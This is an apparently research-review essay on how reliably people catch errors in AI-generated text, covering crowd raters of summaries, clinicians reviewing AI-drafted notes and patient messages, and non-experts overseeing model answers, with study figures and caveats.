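Pagnoni and colleagues also recruited from Amazon Mechanical Turk but got a very different result. The majority vote of three workers agreed almost perfectly with an expert, with a kappa of 0.86 on 201 items. Pagnoni and colleagues trained the workers, required a score above 85% on a qualifying test, and used planted errors to check them during the job. The workers also answered a yes-or-no question about one sentence at a time. Pagnoni and colleagues cite an earlier study by Falke and colleagues, in which agreement with experts was 0.65 for three workers and never above 0.74, even with more than nine. Better training and a narrower question may therefore help more than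 extra people. The comparison with SummEval is loose, though, because experts gave most SummEval summaries near-perfect consistency scores, which alone lowers a correlation.

The most worrying crowd results are in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo. Models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some with hidden instructions to sound assertive or cautious. Crowd workers checked the outputs for errors, and the authors carefully checked a subset. An output is "inconsistent" if it misrepresents information in the request, which for a summary includes the article.

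| Style of output | Inconsistent: crowd | Inconsistent: authors | Factually wrong: crowd | Factually wrong: authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authors found the most errors in the assertive outputs, while the crowd found the fewest there. If the authors' subset was typical and every crowd flag was correct, the crowd found at most 58% of the inconsistent outputs in the cautious style, a third in the neutral style and 13% in the assertive style. The authors' percentages come from only about 60 outputs per style, so the 19.3% is roughly 11 outputs. The authors also knew what they were testing. Still, the gap is large and in the same direction for both kinds of error.

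Hosking and colleagues found signs that raters form a general impression of an output first and let it influence their other judgments. As an attention check, they paired some outputs with requests the outputs didn't answer. Raters correctly marked these outputs as irrelevant, but they also marked more of them as factually wrong, even though an off-topic output can be true. A separate group of raters gave each output a single overall quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered that score far more than a factual error or an inconsistency did.

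Raters agreed least on factual errors (AC1 of 0.64) and most on refusals (0.94). A refusal is obvious from the output, but raters had to look up facts to check them.

### Which errors are harder to find

A 2021 competition on finding mistakes in computer-written basketball reports gives a breakdown by type of mistake. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, had three screened crowd workers check each report against game statistics. Each worker took 20 to 30 minutes to check about 300 words, and the checking cost around $30 per report. Their combined list of 622 mistakes in 30 reports served as the ground truth. The only entry that was not fully automatic, from Laval University, used a single rater who worked from a draft in which software had highlighted possible mistakes.

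| Type of mistake | Found by the rater with highlights | Found by the best automatic entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | 92% | 75% |
| Number | 86% | 78% |
| Misleading in context | 75% | 0% |
| Word | 68% | 51% |
| Statement too hard to check | 24% | 0% |
| All types | 84% | 69% |

The rater did best on names and numbers, which a person can compare directly with a table of statistics. Checking a word often takes a small calculation or a judgment. "Out-scored" requires adding up two teams' points, and the workers sometimes disagreed about whether a player "led" the team if he scored most but a teammate played better overall. Other statements mislead in context, such as when a report names one team's leading scorer and then says that another man "added 15 points", though he played for the opponents. The highlights covered none of these context errors, so the rater must have found them by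 reading. The highlights covered half of the statements that were too hard to check, but the rater's final list contained only 24% of such statements, so the rater had apparently dismissed some correct warnings.

These results come from one person and measure how well that person reproduced the list made by the three workers. The workers probably missed some mistakes too. They were told to look at no more than four earlier games, so a claim about a player's season average counted as uncheckable.

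Many of the 84 mistakes that every automatic entry missed can be caught only by combining information from several places. In 14 cases, the report called someone the "only other" player to reach some total. To check this, a reader has to look at every player on the team and remember which ones the report has already mentioned.

Longer sources should make errors harder to catch, but the evidence is limited. Krishna and colleagues planted errors in 50 clauses from summaries of stories about 5,000 words long, and mixed them with 50 correct clauses. Raters judged 93% correctly, and highlighting likely passages in the story didn't help. The planted errors were swapped names and inserted negations, which are among the easier kinds to find. Raters spent a median of 116 seconds per clause on the first five clauses of a summary but 41 seconds per clause overall, probably because they knew the story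 by the later clauses. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* conjectures that long sources limited its raters' accuracy to 77%. FaithBench's raters disagreed badly at first even though most of its passages are under 400 words. None of these studies varied only the length while keeping the errors the same, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Some evidence on paraphrase comes from the raters themselves. Krishna and colleagues' raters constantly used keyword search, which they found good for names but poor for emotions or anything with synonyms. They found clauses easiest to verify when the summary had copied them almost word for word. Before marking a clause as wrong, they had to search the entire source. *FEQA* (2020) left out copied sentences because they were very likely to be faithful, so its raters faced a harder set than an ordinary reader would.

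Whether people catch an error may depend most on how much inference it takes to spot. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the original labels of RAGTruth, a large collection of model outputs based on supplied documents, with a refined version that labels 3,540 more errors. About 39% of the additions are generalizations that go beyond the source, 25% are mistakes in numbers or logic, and 18% are inferences stated as fact. A reader who only matched names and dates would notice few of them.

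### Second looks at old labels

Several recent projects used language models to find labels that might be wrong, and then had people decide. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) sampled 160 items from each of four datasets. Two authors re-examined every item on which the models disagreed with the original label, without seeing either verdict. In the sample from Maynez and colleagues' data, the models disputed 39% of the labels, and 17% of all labels in the sample turned out to be wrong. The error rates in the other three datasets ranged from 6% to 21%. The true rates could be higher, since nobody rechecked the items on which the models and the original raters agreed.

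*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a similar effort that counted individual errors. People reviewed errors suggested by a model and accepted enough of them to raise the total from 1,627 to 2,131. They also found errors in 128 summaries that the original raters had passed as consistent. The original raters had therefore found about 76% of the errors now known, and their true detection rate is lower if other errors remain undiscovered.

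Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, compared the labels in SummEval and a smaller news dataset, QAGS-C, with the judgments of GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two of the authors then settled 141 disputed summaries. When both models disagreed with the original label, the authors sided with the models 71% of the time on QAGS-C and 87% on SummEval. Both models flagged an error in 44 summaries originally labeled consistent, and the authors agreed with them on 43. Both models found no error in another 40 summaries originally labeled as containing one, but the authors agreed on only 27.

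So the original raters had made both kinds of mistake, but the figure of 43 out of 44 calls for some caution. The authors could see each model's explanation and the words it flagged, while the original label came without reasons. They tended to agree with flags in general, including in 26 of the 31 cases where only Gemini flagged a summary. Nahum and colleagues' lower figures are more trustworthy on this point because their experts judged blind.

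### Missed errors and ambiguous labels

If a rater changes a label after someone points to a particular phrase, the rater most likely overlooked that phrase the first time. Most of the 504 errors added in the 2025 re-examination appear to be oversights of this kind. But some disagreements persist even when all the raters are looking at the same words.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) re-examines some of FaithBench's labels. In one passage, Turkey had warned a jet to leave "its airspace", and whether the summary is right depends on whose airspace "its" refers to. Another passage reports that the Booker Prize is in its 46th year, and the summary calls it the 2014 prize. All the original raters marked this as consistent, but readers cannot confirm the year from the passage alone. The raters' agreement did not make the label correct, because they had probably applied a looser rule than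 the definition required. Maynez and colleagues describe a similar borderline case, in which an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, and the summary writes "President Obama". They count this as a hallucination, though most readers would accept it.

The sports reports contain a different ambiguity. One sentence credited a player with 30 points, six rebounds and seven assists that belonged to a teammate. Raters can agree that the sentence is wrong but disagree about whether it contains one wrong name or three wrong numbers. Thomson and Reiter told raters to choose the smallest correction, but on a more complicated sentence two raters marked seven mistakes and the third marked nine. The third rater would score worse on a detection rate for individual mistakes, despite having plainly noticed the problem.

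Atasoy and colleagues' study gives a rough estimate of how often people still disagree when they are unlikely to have missed something. The two authors saw the same explanations and highlighted phrases, and before any discussion they agreed on 88% of the disputed QAGS-C summaries and 83% of the SummEval ones. They therefore disagreed on 12% to 17% of summaries that were already contentious. The estimate is limited because it comes from only two people, and one of them may still have overlooked something.

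*Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) proposes removing sentences with two reasonable readings before measuring error detection, so that raters don't lose marks for choosing one of them. The resulting detection rate is cleaner but applies only to clear cases. Someone reviewing a real summary still has to accept or reject the ambiguous sentences.

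## Clinicians checking AI-drafted notes and patient messages

Clinicians who review AI drafts usually know the subject, and often the patient, but may have little except memory to check the draft against. People who check a summary against an article, by contrast, have the source in front of them but may know little about the subject.

AI models now commonly draft replies to the questions patients send through a clinic's online portal, and the clinician edits and sends them. Models also commonly draft the notes that document visits. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes how these "AI scribes" work. A microphone records the consultation, software transcribes it, a language model turns the transcript into a note, and the clinician reviews and approves the note before it enters the patient's record. Products differ in whether they keep the recording and transcript.

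### Four bad drafts out of eighteen

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested the review of portal messages in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area edited AI-drafted replies to 18 messages in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

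- a misspelled medication name
- out-of-date guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about stomach viruses to a message describing a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that researchers scored the message each physician "sent" by checking whether the physician's edits had eliminated the error. Fixing the misspelling takes one word, but the reply about the child needs different advice altogether and may not contain any single sentence that looks wrong. This scoring is also stricter than checking whether physicians noticed the error, because a physician who suspected a clot and meant to phone the patient would still count as having missed it if the message went out unchanged.

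For each of the four errors, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to respond adequately, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. Only five flagged the ketoacidosis. On average, physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors, and one corrected all four.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each erroneous draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each draft without correcting the error, which makes an edit weak evidence that someone checked the message.

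Twenty physicians are enough to show that misses like these are common. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate among similar physicians runs from about 43% to 82%. For 15 of 20, it runs from about 53% to 89%. These intervals overlap too much to show which of the four errors was hardest to catch. Testing only four errors is a bigger limitation than testing only 20 physicians, because one misspelling can't represent all misspellings.

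It is also unclear whether physicians would do better or worse with real patients. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians grew less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Serious errors are probably rarer in practice than four in 18 drafts, which could make physicians even less vigilant. But the physicians in the study may have read less carefully because they knew no patient would receive the replies.

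After the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Clinicians' satisfaction with a drafting tool therefore seems to be a poor indicator of whether they are catching its errors.

### A fall from 63.6% to 7.8%

O'Kane and colleagues cite a much more encouraging result, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which followed 217 notes that physicians at two American health systems dictated in 2016. The percentages are shares of notes with at least one clinically significant error, meaning one that could plausibly change how someone interprets the note and so affect the patient's future care.

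| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech-recognition output | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After a professional transcriptionist's edits | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| After the physician's review and signature | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

Most of the improvement happened before the physicians saw the text. Transcriptionists corrected it first, reducing the number of clinically significant errors from 468 to 41. Physicians then reduced the remaining errors by about half, to 21. These are net figures, since anyone who edits a note can also add errors. The scribe workflow that O'Kane and colleagues describe has no transcriptionist, so the physicians' step is the relevant comparison.

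Half is still better than the one-third that Biro's physicians caught, but the conditions were very different. Zhou's physicians were reading their own words, typically about a day after the transcription came back. Speech-recognition errors can also be obvious nonsense, as when "follow up in 3 to 5 d" became "neck veins are evaluated" in one note. On the other hand, Zhou's physicians were left with only the errors that a professional had missed, which were presumably harder to catch than average. One order for oxycodone lost the abbreviation for "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it.

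The study's ground truth is good but imperfect. Two annotators compared the notes with a careful transcript of the audio, but in a subset with 329 known errors, both independently found only 171. Most of the others were minor changes to ordinary English words.

### Errors in AI-scribe notes

When a language model summarizes a conversation, its mistakes can be more plausible than a speech recognizer's. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes. AI models proposed errors in the resulting 565 notes, and other model runs tried to refute them. In 31.3% of the notes, at least one proposed error was not refuted. Two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations.

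The measured error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of proposed errors it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. A clinician's detection rate would vary too, because a lenient standard adds many small errors that a busy reader might reasonably leave alone.

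Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied unedited AI-drafted notes from real visits at the University of California, Davis. Physicians rated 356 drafts of their own notes. They reported omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and real information wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%. They thought 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes. These figures include only errors the physicians noticed.

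In a separate set of 960 notes from the same pilot, physicians left 14.9% unedited. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) treats this as a sign that people stop checking a tool that is usually right, but these notes may have needed no edits, since physicians gave a perfect score to 68% of the drafts they rated. The differences between physicians are more worrying. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% depending on the physician, and the quality of their drafts seems unlikely to have varied that much.

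Neither set of notes shows how many errors reached the patient's record. If serious errors were as common in the unedited notes as in the rated ones, about eight in every thousand notes would have entered the record unedited with a serious error. The real figure could be lower if physicians recognized which drafts needed editing, or higher once edited notes are included, since the physicians in Biro's study often edited a message without fixing the error.

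In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared drafts with final versions for 200 notes by 73 clinicians and grouped the changes into 713 passages. About 40% of the passages involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medications and 26% diagnoses, with some counted more than once. One clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", which gives a usable dose of the epilepsy drug. Others softened "due to" to "likely due to".

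Some of these edits are clearly corrections, and others may reflect a clinician's style or the habits of a specialty. Guo and colleagues didn't check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct. They also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the study can't show how often clinicians missed an error and left the draft unchanged.

### Are omissions harder to catch?

O'Kane and colleagues think omissions may be particularly hard to spot in AI-drafted notes. False text can at least strike the reader as odd. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language draft in which the heart drug nebivolol had become "patient reports no fun". If the AI scribe had left the drug out instead, the note would have read normally.

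Clinicians have an advantage over other readers here because they were in the room. Physicians do notice some omissions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on AI summaries of patients' charts and reported missing information more often than invented information. As with Taylor's figures, this could mean that omissions are easy to notice or only that they are very common.

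Planted errors allow a more direct comparison. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as objective errors. AI judges did much worse on omissions when Fox and colleagues gave them pairs of notes that differed by one error. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%. Fox and colleagues conclude that the weakness seems specific to AI judges rather than common to reviewing in general. However, the physician result comes from 20 physicians and four errors, which is too few to rule out a sizeable difference in how often physicians catch the two kinds of error.

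Zhou's counts suggest at most a small difference between dropped and added words. The signed notes contained 4.7% as many dropped-word errors as the original speech-recognition output, and 3.7% as many added-word errors. These counts cover only single words, and a missing word often breaks its sentence, while a summary that omits an allergy may show no sign of the omission. It is therefore plausible that clinicians are worse at catching omissions of whole facts, but these studies don't establish it.

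It can also be unclear whether an omission is an error. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written reference notes against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the British notes, more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. Some of those facts mattered, but clinicians writing a good note also leave some things out on purpose.

### The cost of editing

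Checking an AI draft is only worthwhile if it takes less effort than writing the text. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much editing AI-drafted replies to patient portal messages would need. It uses 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at one American health system, about 144,000 of them as training data. Clinicians wrote the replies in these exchanges, although Dartmouth's news report on the work, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes a portal that uses AI to draft replies. The researchers tested the models on three sets of 100 to 300 messages. They had a model compare each draft with a clinician's reply and estimate the edits needed to turn one into the other, and did not watch clinicians edit the drafts.

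The main score works roughly as follows. Let M be the number of sentences in the draft that match the clinician's reply, A the number the clinician would have to add, and D the number to delete:

score = 2M / (2M + A + D)

The best models scored 0.25 to 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 25% to 26% reduction in edits. But the formula compares editing the draft with deleting all of it and writing the whole reply. Suppose a draft has ten sentences and the clinician wants to send four, two of which are already there. The clinician deletes eight sentences and adds two, making 10 edits. Deleting all ten and writing four would take 14, so the draft saves 29%. A clinician starting from a blank page would write only four sentences. Deleting is quicker than writing, so the draft may still help, but the score doesn't show that it saves time.

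The team plans to study actual editing time. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that a draft has a substantial benefit only if clinicians edit less than 30% of it.

A draft can score low without being wrong. When Seegmiller and colleagues scored one clinician's reply as if it were a draft of another clinician's, the average was 0.24. The best models therefore came about as close to a particular clinician's reply as a colleague did. Much of the estimated editing is a matter of preference, so counting every edit as an error would greatly overstate the number of errors.

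Some differences do look clinically important. Models with minimal instructions asked about symptoms in 2% of their replies, while clinicians asked in 36%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, and clinicians in 34%. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea. The AI suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet, while a physician asked whether she might be pregnant. Like the reply about the child's stomach bug, the draft offered a plausible explanation when the patient's message called for a different one.

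Clinicians don't have to use every draft. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts, nearly always had to edit them before sending, and didn't consistently save time. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that some clinicians use AI scribes only for the sections they consider reliable. These choices may keep errors out of the record even when nobody detects them. Simulations that give physicians a fixed set of drafts will mostly miss this effect.

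### Knowledge, time and deference

A physician may leave an error in a draft because they lack the knowledge or time to correct it, or because they trust the text since a model wrote it. Biro's results don't distinguish between these reasons. Lack of knowledge seems unlikely to explain missing a child's ketoacidosis with textbook signs, but it could explain missing a change in vaccination guidance. Asking similar physicians to answer the same messages without drafts would help distinguish between the reasons.

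Clinicians may plausibly miss errors because they lack time, since careful review is slow. O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note. At that rate, 20 notes take an hour and a half. Biro and colleagues mention workload and burnout as possible reasons for the misses, but testing this would require randomly assigning physicians more or less time.

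The best evidence on deference comes from teachers. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. Half the teachers, chosen at random, read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an AI had. A checklist stated which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could easily work out the fair mark. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for the rest, so the 5 was either too harsh or too lenient. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

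When the original mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it chose marks that were on average 1.4 points from the fair one, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought an AI had given it. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the estimated gap was 0.30 points, or 22% of the figure for a colleague's mark. The 22% refers to the size of the remaining error, not to the number of teachers who corrected the mark.

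Neither ignorance nor haste easily explains that difference, since the checklist revealed the answer and random assignment should have put similar numbers of hurried teachers in both groups. The experiment therefore isolates deference much better than any of the clinical studies.

But most of the error that remained after the teachers' corrections had nothing to do with deference to AI. A teacher who left the 5 alone would have been 3 points out. Teachers correcting a colleague's mark were still 1.4 points out on average when the mark was harsh and 1.9 when it was lenient. Perhaps they stayed close to whatever mark they saw first, or disagreed with the marking scheme. Biro's physicians might likewise have missed many of the same errors in a colleague's drafts.

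When the mark was too lenient, the AI label made no statistically significant difference. That estimate was imprecise, but an analysis of both groups together supported a real difference in the label's effect between harsh and lenient marks. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers saw a harsh AI grader as more competent. That explanation is shaky because teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both cases, and did so only after choosing their own marks.

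Professionals can also trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The form of the help may matter, since the radiologists had a prediction to combine with their own information, whereas Biro's physicians had a finished reply they could send unchanged.

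## Judging answers in subjects the rater does not know

The clinicians who missed errors in AI drafts knew medicine, but AI companies also need ratings of answers in subjects the rater may not know, such as organic chemistry or the law of evidence. Such a rater can search the web, question the model, or weigh arguments for and against its answer. The rater can also simply defer to the model, which takes no effort and gives the right verdict whenever the model is right.

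A rater who does not know the subject can search for information, but this helps only if they can recognize a relevant page and understand it. They can also question the model, which may expose a contradiction. If they weigh arguments instead, the better-argued side may be wrong.

### Searching without the background

In 2023, Rein and colleagues released GPQA, 448 four-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be "Google-proof". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34% right, after an average of more than 30 minutes with unrestricted web access. Guessing would get 25% right on average. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions that the experts later judged to be flawed.

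If the non-experts found the answer to a share k of the questions and guessed among the four options on the rest, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.34, so k is 12%. They would have found the answer to about one question in eight, with more than half an hour of searching.

GPQA's non-experts answered questions but didn't judge a model's answers, so their score isn't a detection rate. A rater can sometimes see that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. But suppose a rater works out an answer alone and flags the model's answer whenever the two differ. If the rater is right 34% of the time and otherwise picks each of the three wrong options equally often, the rater will flag 78% of the model's wrong answers but also 66% of its right ones, which gives a d′ of only about 0.36. Nearly all of the 78% detection rate is due to the rater often being wrong and so disagreeing with most answers, whether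 or not they are right.

### Questioning the model

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested whether people could do better by talking to the model. Scalable oversight means supervising models in ways that still work once models outperform their supervisors. The researchers ran a simplified sandwiching experiment with Anthropic's chatbot on two tasks: MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level, and QuALITY, which asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had only five minutes for each QuALITY question.

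| | MMLU | QuALITY |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People questioning the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People questioning the model did much better than people alone or the model alone. They asked it for facts and definitions before asking for an answer. Some put each option to it as a separate true-or-false question and restarted the conversation each time so it couldn't repeat itself. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the story for them.

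The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and results from four people on each task. The researchers left out a fifth person on each task who had done far better than the others without help. They also revealed the correct answer after each question, which nobody can do when supervising a model on questions with unknown answers. Participants also became overconfident. Their combined vote carried the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 MMLU questions, but it was right on 81% of them.

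In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts and found that, on MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. Participants did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

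By a rough calculation, that strategy could score about 76%, almost exactly what the participants achieved. If people alone scored 57.2% by knowing some answers and guessing the others, they knew about 43%. If they deferred to the model on the remaining 57%, and it was right on 57.2% of those, they would score 43 + 57 × 0.572. This assumes that people can tell what they know and that the model does equally well on the questions they don't know. Those questions are probably harder for the model too, in which case the strategy would score somewhat lower and questioning the model may explain the rest.

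The transcripts don't prove that people deferred. People presumably ask more about harder questions, so longer conversations would end in wrong answers more often even if the questioning helped. Participants also averaged 4.5 messages before a correct answer, so they often did more than accept the first reply.

The reanalysis does not overturn the original finding that people with the model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. Nor does it weaken the QuALITY result, since Recchia and colleagues found no link there between conversation length and accuracy, and participants could check quotations against the story. But it removes much of the reason to think that the MMLU participants were catching errors in subjects they didn't know. If the gain came from combining people's own knowledge with information from the model, it will shrink as models learn what people know.

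### Accuracy without detection

A rater who defers to the model can become more accurate while catching none of its errors. For example, a model might answer 100 two-choice questions and get 75 right, while a rater working alone would get 60% right, whether or not the model was right. Alone, the rater would answer 60 questions correctly and catch 15 of the model's 25 errors. If the rater instead accepted all the model's answers, they would be right on 75 questions but catch no errors.

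| What the rater does | Wrong answers flagged (of 25) | Right answers flagged (of 75) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers alone and flags every difference | 15 | 30 | 60% |
| Accepts every answer | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Knows 20% of the answers and defers on the rest | 5 | 0 | 80% |

The rater gains 15 points of accuracy by no longer checking answers, but then catches no errors. The rater in the bottom row is more accurate than the model, but catches errors only on questions they could have answered on their own. A better model that knows everything this rater knows would not make the five errors the rater catches here.

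More generally, let a be the model's accuracy, D the rater's detection rate and F the false alarm rate. Compared with accepting everything, the rater's flags change accuracy by

(1 − a) × D − a × F

Checking makes a rater more accurate than accepting every answer only if D / F, the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, is greater than a / (1 − a), where a is the share of answers the model gets right. The detection rate must be more than 3 times the false alarm rate when the model is right 75% of the time, more than 9 times at 90%, and more than 99 times at 99%. As models improve, a rater whose skill stays the same will eventually be more accurate by accepting every answer.

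Accuracy alone can't show whether people are overseeing a model or just agreeing with it, so researchers have to report results separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong.

### When the model was right and when it was wrong

Study 1 in an extended version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) allows such a split. Each of 192 people recruited online answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. The researchers had already put each question directly to GPT-3.5, a long-superseded OpenAI model, and they arranged for it to be right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants first gave a probability for each option, then questioned the model, without using the web, and gave their final probabilities. The researchers told them that the model was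 right most of the time but not always.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was significantly below the model's 75%. They moved towards the model's original answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Someone who started at 50% and made the average shift would have ended up 82% confident in the model's answer when it was right and 69% confident when it was wrong.

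Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 ended up with the correct answer. There were only two options, so rejecting the wrong answer meant choosing the right one, and the detection rate was 37.5%. For overall accuracy to be 71%, participants must have got about 82% of the other questions right. Their false alarm rate was therefore about 18% (counting anyone who stayed at 50%), and d′ was about 0.6. They could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but their detection rate was only about twice their false alarm rate, so they would have scored higher by always agreeing with the model.

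Many of the 72 correct answers weren't catches. In 20 cases the model switched to supporting the correct option during the conversation. Six participants had learned nothing useful, four had apparently entered the opposite of what they meant, one already knew the answer, and one had broken the rules by using an outside source. In the other 40 cases, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. Those 40 catches are 21% of the wrong answers. That figure may be high for current purposes, because questioning works less well on a model that doesn't contradict itself.

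The researchers also tested whether reading arguments first helps. Before the conversation, half the participants read one argument from the model for each option. Their final answers were 73% correct, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned test found no significant difference in how much the two groups improved. The arguments made people follow the model less. For someone who started out 50% confident in the model's answer, the average shift would have raised that confidence to 74% with the arguments and 83% without them.

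In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. Part of this may be general scepticism, which raises the detection rate without improving d′. The planned test of whether arguments helped people separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones found no significant effect. But general scepticism should also have made people less accurate where the model was right, and the researchers saw no matching loss. Showing both sides therefore looks promising for catching errors, but this experiment can't establish that it works.

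### Research that raises confidence in wrong answers

Participants in Study 2 had a much better chance to check answers than people given seven minutes with a chatbot and no web access. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to work through 48 two-choice questions in much the same subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions. Half the participants also received six research questions, written by the model, to help them check its answer.

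Participants got 73% right with the research questions and 74% without them, so neither group did better than if they had accepted every answer. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so their judgments still gave some indication of which answers were right.

One possible reason, based on participants' notes, is that they often searched for something that contradicted the model, found nothing and took this as support for its answer. One participant who could not follow a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes.

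Finding no contradiction can be evidence that an answer is right, if a search would probably have turned one up for a wrong answer. But someone who weighed the evidence correctly would lose confidence in wrong answers on average, even if they gained confidence in a few, so the participants' rising confidence looks like a mistake. The web may have happened to be misleading on these 12 questions, though, or participants may have trusted the model too little at first and then corrected for it. The study also can't show whether participants were deferring to an AI or sticking with whatever answer came first, which the teachers' grading experiment could.

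Participants' confidence in wrong answers still rose in a second wave of the study, which paid them an extra $15 for each correct answer. The research questions may have been too weak. For every wrong answer, an expert thought at least one of the six questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, but only 39% of the questions overall were judged likely to do so.

Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the questions without seeing any AI answer. They got 73% right on average, about the same as the people who saw GPT-4's answers. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, and another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison. If people who search alone were just as accurate on the questions the model gets wrong as on the rest, comparing their answers with the model's would expose 73% of its errors, but they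 would also question 27% of its right answers. However, questions that are hard for a model may also be hard for people, in which case they would catch fewer of its errors.

### Where people are right and the AI is wrong

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) measured this overlap on a much wider range of tasks. More than 420 people without specialist expertise answered 1,886 items from nine sources, with at least three people per item, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered the same items. The table gives the accuracy of the people's majority vote and of the model on the items set aside for testing.

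| Source and task | People | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA Verified: short factual questions | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| FACTS Search: questions needing web searches | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| QuALITY: questions about long stories | 61.1% | 80.6% |
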